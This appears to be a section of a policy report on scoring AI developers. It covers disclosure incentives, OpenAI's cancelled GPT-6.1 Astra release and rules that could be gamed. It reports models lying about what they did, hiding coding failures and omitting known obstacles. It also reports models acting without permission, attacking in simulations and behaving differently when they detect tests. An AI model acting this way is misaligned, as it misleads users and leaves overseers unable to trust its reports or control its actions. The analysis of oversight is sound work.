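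Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 its parliament gave pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Controllers' performance is very unlikely to have worsened enough to explain that increase. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't all be due to the protection, and a rise in reports doesn't prove that flying became safer.

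In terms of the formula, protection from punishment sets *C* close to *P*, which ought to remove the incentive to be careful. It doesn't in aviation because pilots' mistakes put their own lives at risk, which is a much stronger incentive than punishment. AI developers don't share their users' risk, so a scorecard that copied the protection in full would give up more of the incentive to be careful than the FAA did. A scorecard also can't offer confidentiality, because its purpose is to publish grades under companies' names.

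A grader that penalizes concealment can encourage disclosure with a smaller credit for fixes. Suppose a fault carries a 10-point penalty, and outsiders would discover it 30% of the time if the developer hid it. A developer that hides the fault loses 3 points on average, while one that admits and repairs it loses 10 points minus the credit, so the developer does better by disclosing only if the credit is above 7. If the grader deducts another 15 points for a discovered fault that the developer knowingly hid, hiding it loses 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points on average, and a credit of just over 2.5 is enough. The smaller credit preserves much more of the incentive to prevent faults.

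It is hard to prove that a developer knew about a problem before launch. Even after a long newspaper investigation, outsiders still don't know exactly what OpenAI's testers had recognised about HH before its release. Without good access to internal records, a grader could rarely apply the extra penalty, and developers would know that.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. This was a withheld release, in which a developer decides not to ship a model after its own tests find a fault. The public doesn't normally learn of such decisions, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained this one in an interview. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety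 concerns*.

The model had got worse on two measures, as Pearl (2026) relates in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*:

- **Deception:** It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done.
- **Seeking authorisation:** It pressed on with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

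GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another respect by becoming less prone to give up on work. Jain said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy when it met an obstacle. The case is therefore a fair parallel to HH, which also did well on something users wanted, though OpenAI let the good results outweigh the doubts only with HH.

Pearl thought that OpenAI had simply built a faulty product and, "to its credit, didn't ship it". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also gave the company "a fair bit of credit" and pointed out that the decision was costly. Some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's developer conference was the next day. Gangwar (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra canceled by OpenAI after it tried to deceive humans*, noted that the company might have announced the model there.

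Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt meant to make OpenAI's technology sound powerful. He doubted this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He objected instead that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone, especially one that had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had been slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

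The cancellation is better evidence of careful testing than the April 2025 rollback, because OpenAI acted before any user encountered the fault. But OpenAI was also under public pressure. Australia's prime minister had announced the Medicare breach only four days earlier, and a model that overstepped its instructions would have been especially awkward to launch that week, so a less careful company might have held it back too.

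Withholding the new model also left GPT-6 Astra in use, just as the rollback had left GG in use. On the day of the cancellation, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson adds that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it had described as real.

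OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. According to OpenAI, the new model and its cheaper companion, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. The comparison was probably with GPT-6 Astra, though Owen couldn't tell.

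OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for being dishonest about its work, then shipped GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related measure. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been a large improvement on the cancelled model. Readers can't tell, because the press accounts of the cancellation give no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with the last model it had released.

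There is even less evidence on the second measure. The main safety findings that Mowshowitz lists include no separate result for seeking authorisation. In those findings, GPT-6.2 Astra was close to GPT-6 Astra on tests of longer, more independent tasks, which isn't very reassuring given the British findings. The new model also showed signs of knowing that it was being tested more often, so good scores may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

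OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the worse result on omitted obstacles. But a grader who awarded points in September for the cancellation would have had good reason to review them in November.

### Three grading rules and how developers could game them

#### Repair credit below the penalty

The simplest rule is to keep the credit for a fix (*C*) below the penalty for the fault (*P*), so a developer always does better by avoiding a fault than by repairing one. A scorecard can still rank a developer that fixes its faults above one that doesn't.

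A developer could get around the limit on credit by claiming it separately for several steps in one repair. OpenAI's response to sycophancy included an emergency change to the system prompt, the rollback and a better-trained model in August. With a penalty of 10 points and a credit of 4 for each step, those three steps would earn 12 points and leave the company two points better off than if nothing had gone wrong. The limit therefore has to apply to the total credit for each fault. A grader should also hold back part of the credit until someone has checked the result, or a developer could collect full credit for restoring a version with the same fault.

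Even a sensible limit may not be enough if the fault is profitable. In OpenAI's tests, people came back to HH more often than to the older model. A company could decide that several weeks of higher use were worth a net loss of six points, especially if few people read the scorecard. The gap between *P* and *C* should therefore be wider for faults that increase use or revenue.

#### Points for documented withheld releases

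Awarding points for withheld releases would make some prevention visible and give developers a reason to publish failures they could easily keep secret. If this rule had existed in April 2025, OpenAI could have earned points by withholding HH and explaining why.

But under this rule, a developer that trains many faulty models and catches them all before release would still earn more points than one that seldom trains a faulty model. The award should therefore be small. A small award is enough because a developer that withholds a faulty model already avoids the penalty for releasing it, so the points only need to give it a reason to disclose the fault publicly.

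The rule would also be easy to exploit. OpenAI built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and released one, and under a loose definition it could have claimed credit for every version it rejected. A company could also announce that it had cancelled a model it never meant to sell, or describe a delay as a cancellation. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over such concerns. The pause was a real precaution, but OpenAI had always said it would release the model eventually, and did so in early September.

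A grader could ask for evidence that the release had been planned, the test results and pass mark that stopped it, and the next model's results on the same tests. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would meet the first condition fairly well, since several outlets reported the October release date. It would fail the second and only partly meet the third, based on the public evidence.

Outside testers can provide a better record. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published the dates and findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request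 in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused them all along, so users might never have been exposed to the weakness. Still, the report is an outside account of a fault that the developer corrected before launch.

#### A heavier penalty for a repeated fault

A first fault may be bad luck, but a second of the same kind suggests that the developer didn't learn from it. xAI would have been an obvious candidate for a larger penalty in July 2025, after its second bad change to Grok's instructions within two months. The FAA's five-year condition works on a similar principle. If the deduction for a repeated fault were 20 points instead of 10 and the credit for a fix stayed at 4, a developer would lose 6 points for the first fault and 16 for the next, giving it a strong reason to fix the cause as well as the symptom.

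Developers would respond by arguing that every fault was new. Flattery, emotional reliance and the encouragement of delusions can look like three problems or one. Developers could also argue that lying about work and leaving out known obstacles are separate faults. OpenAI would struggle to argue this, because its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

The rule could also make postmortems worse by encouraging developers to blame faults on narrow technical causes. If a developer names a broad cause, such as trusting user ratings too much, a grader can more easily call the next fault a repeat. Graders could reduce this incentive by setting the categories themselves, in advance, and basing them on the safeguard that failed. xAI's two failures produced different offensive posts, but both got past its review of prompt changes, so they would share a category. For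 HH, the category would be launching despite testers' unresolved doubts, and a second such launch would count as a repeat even if the new model did not flatter users.
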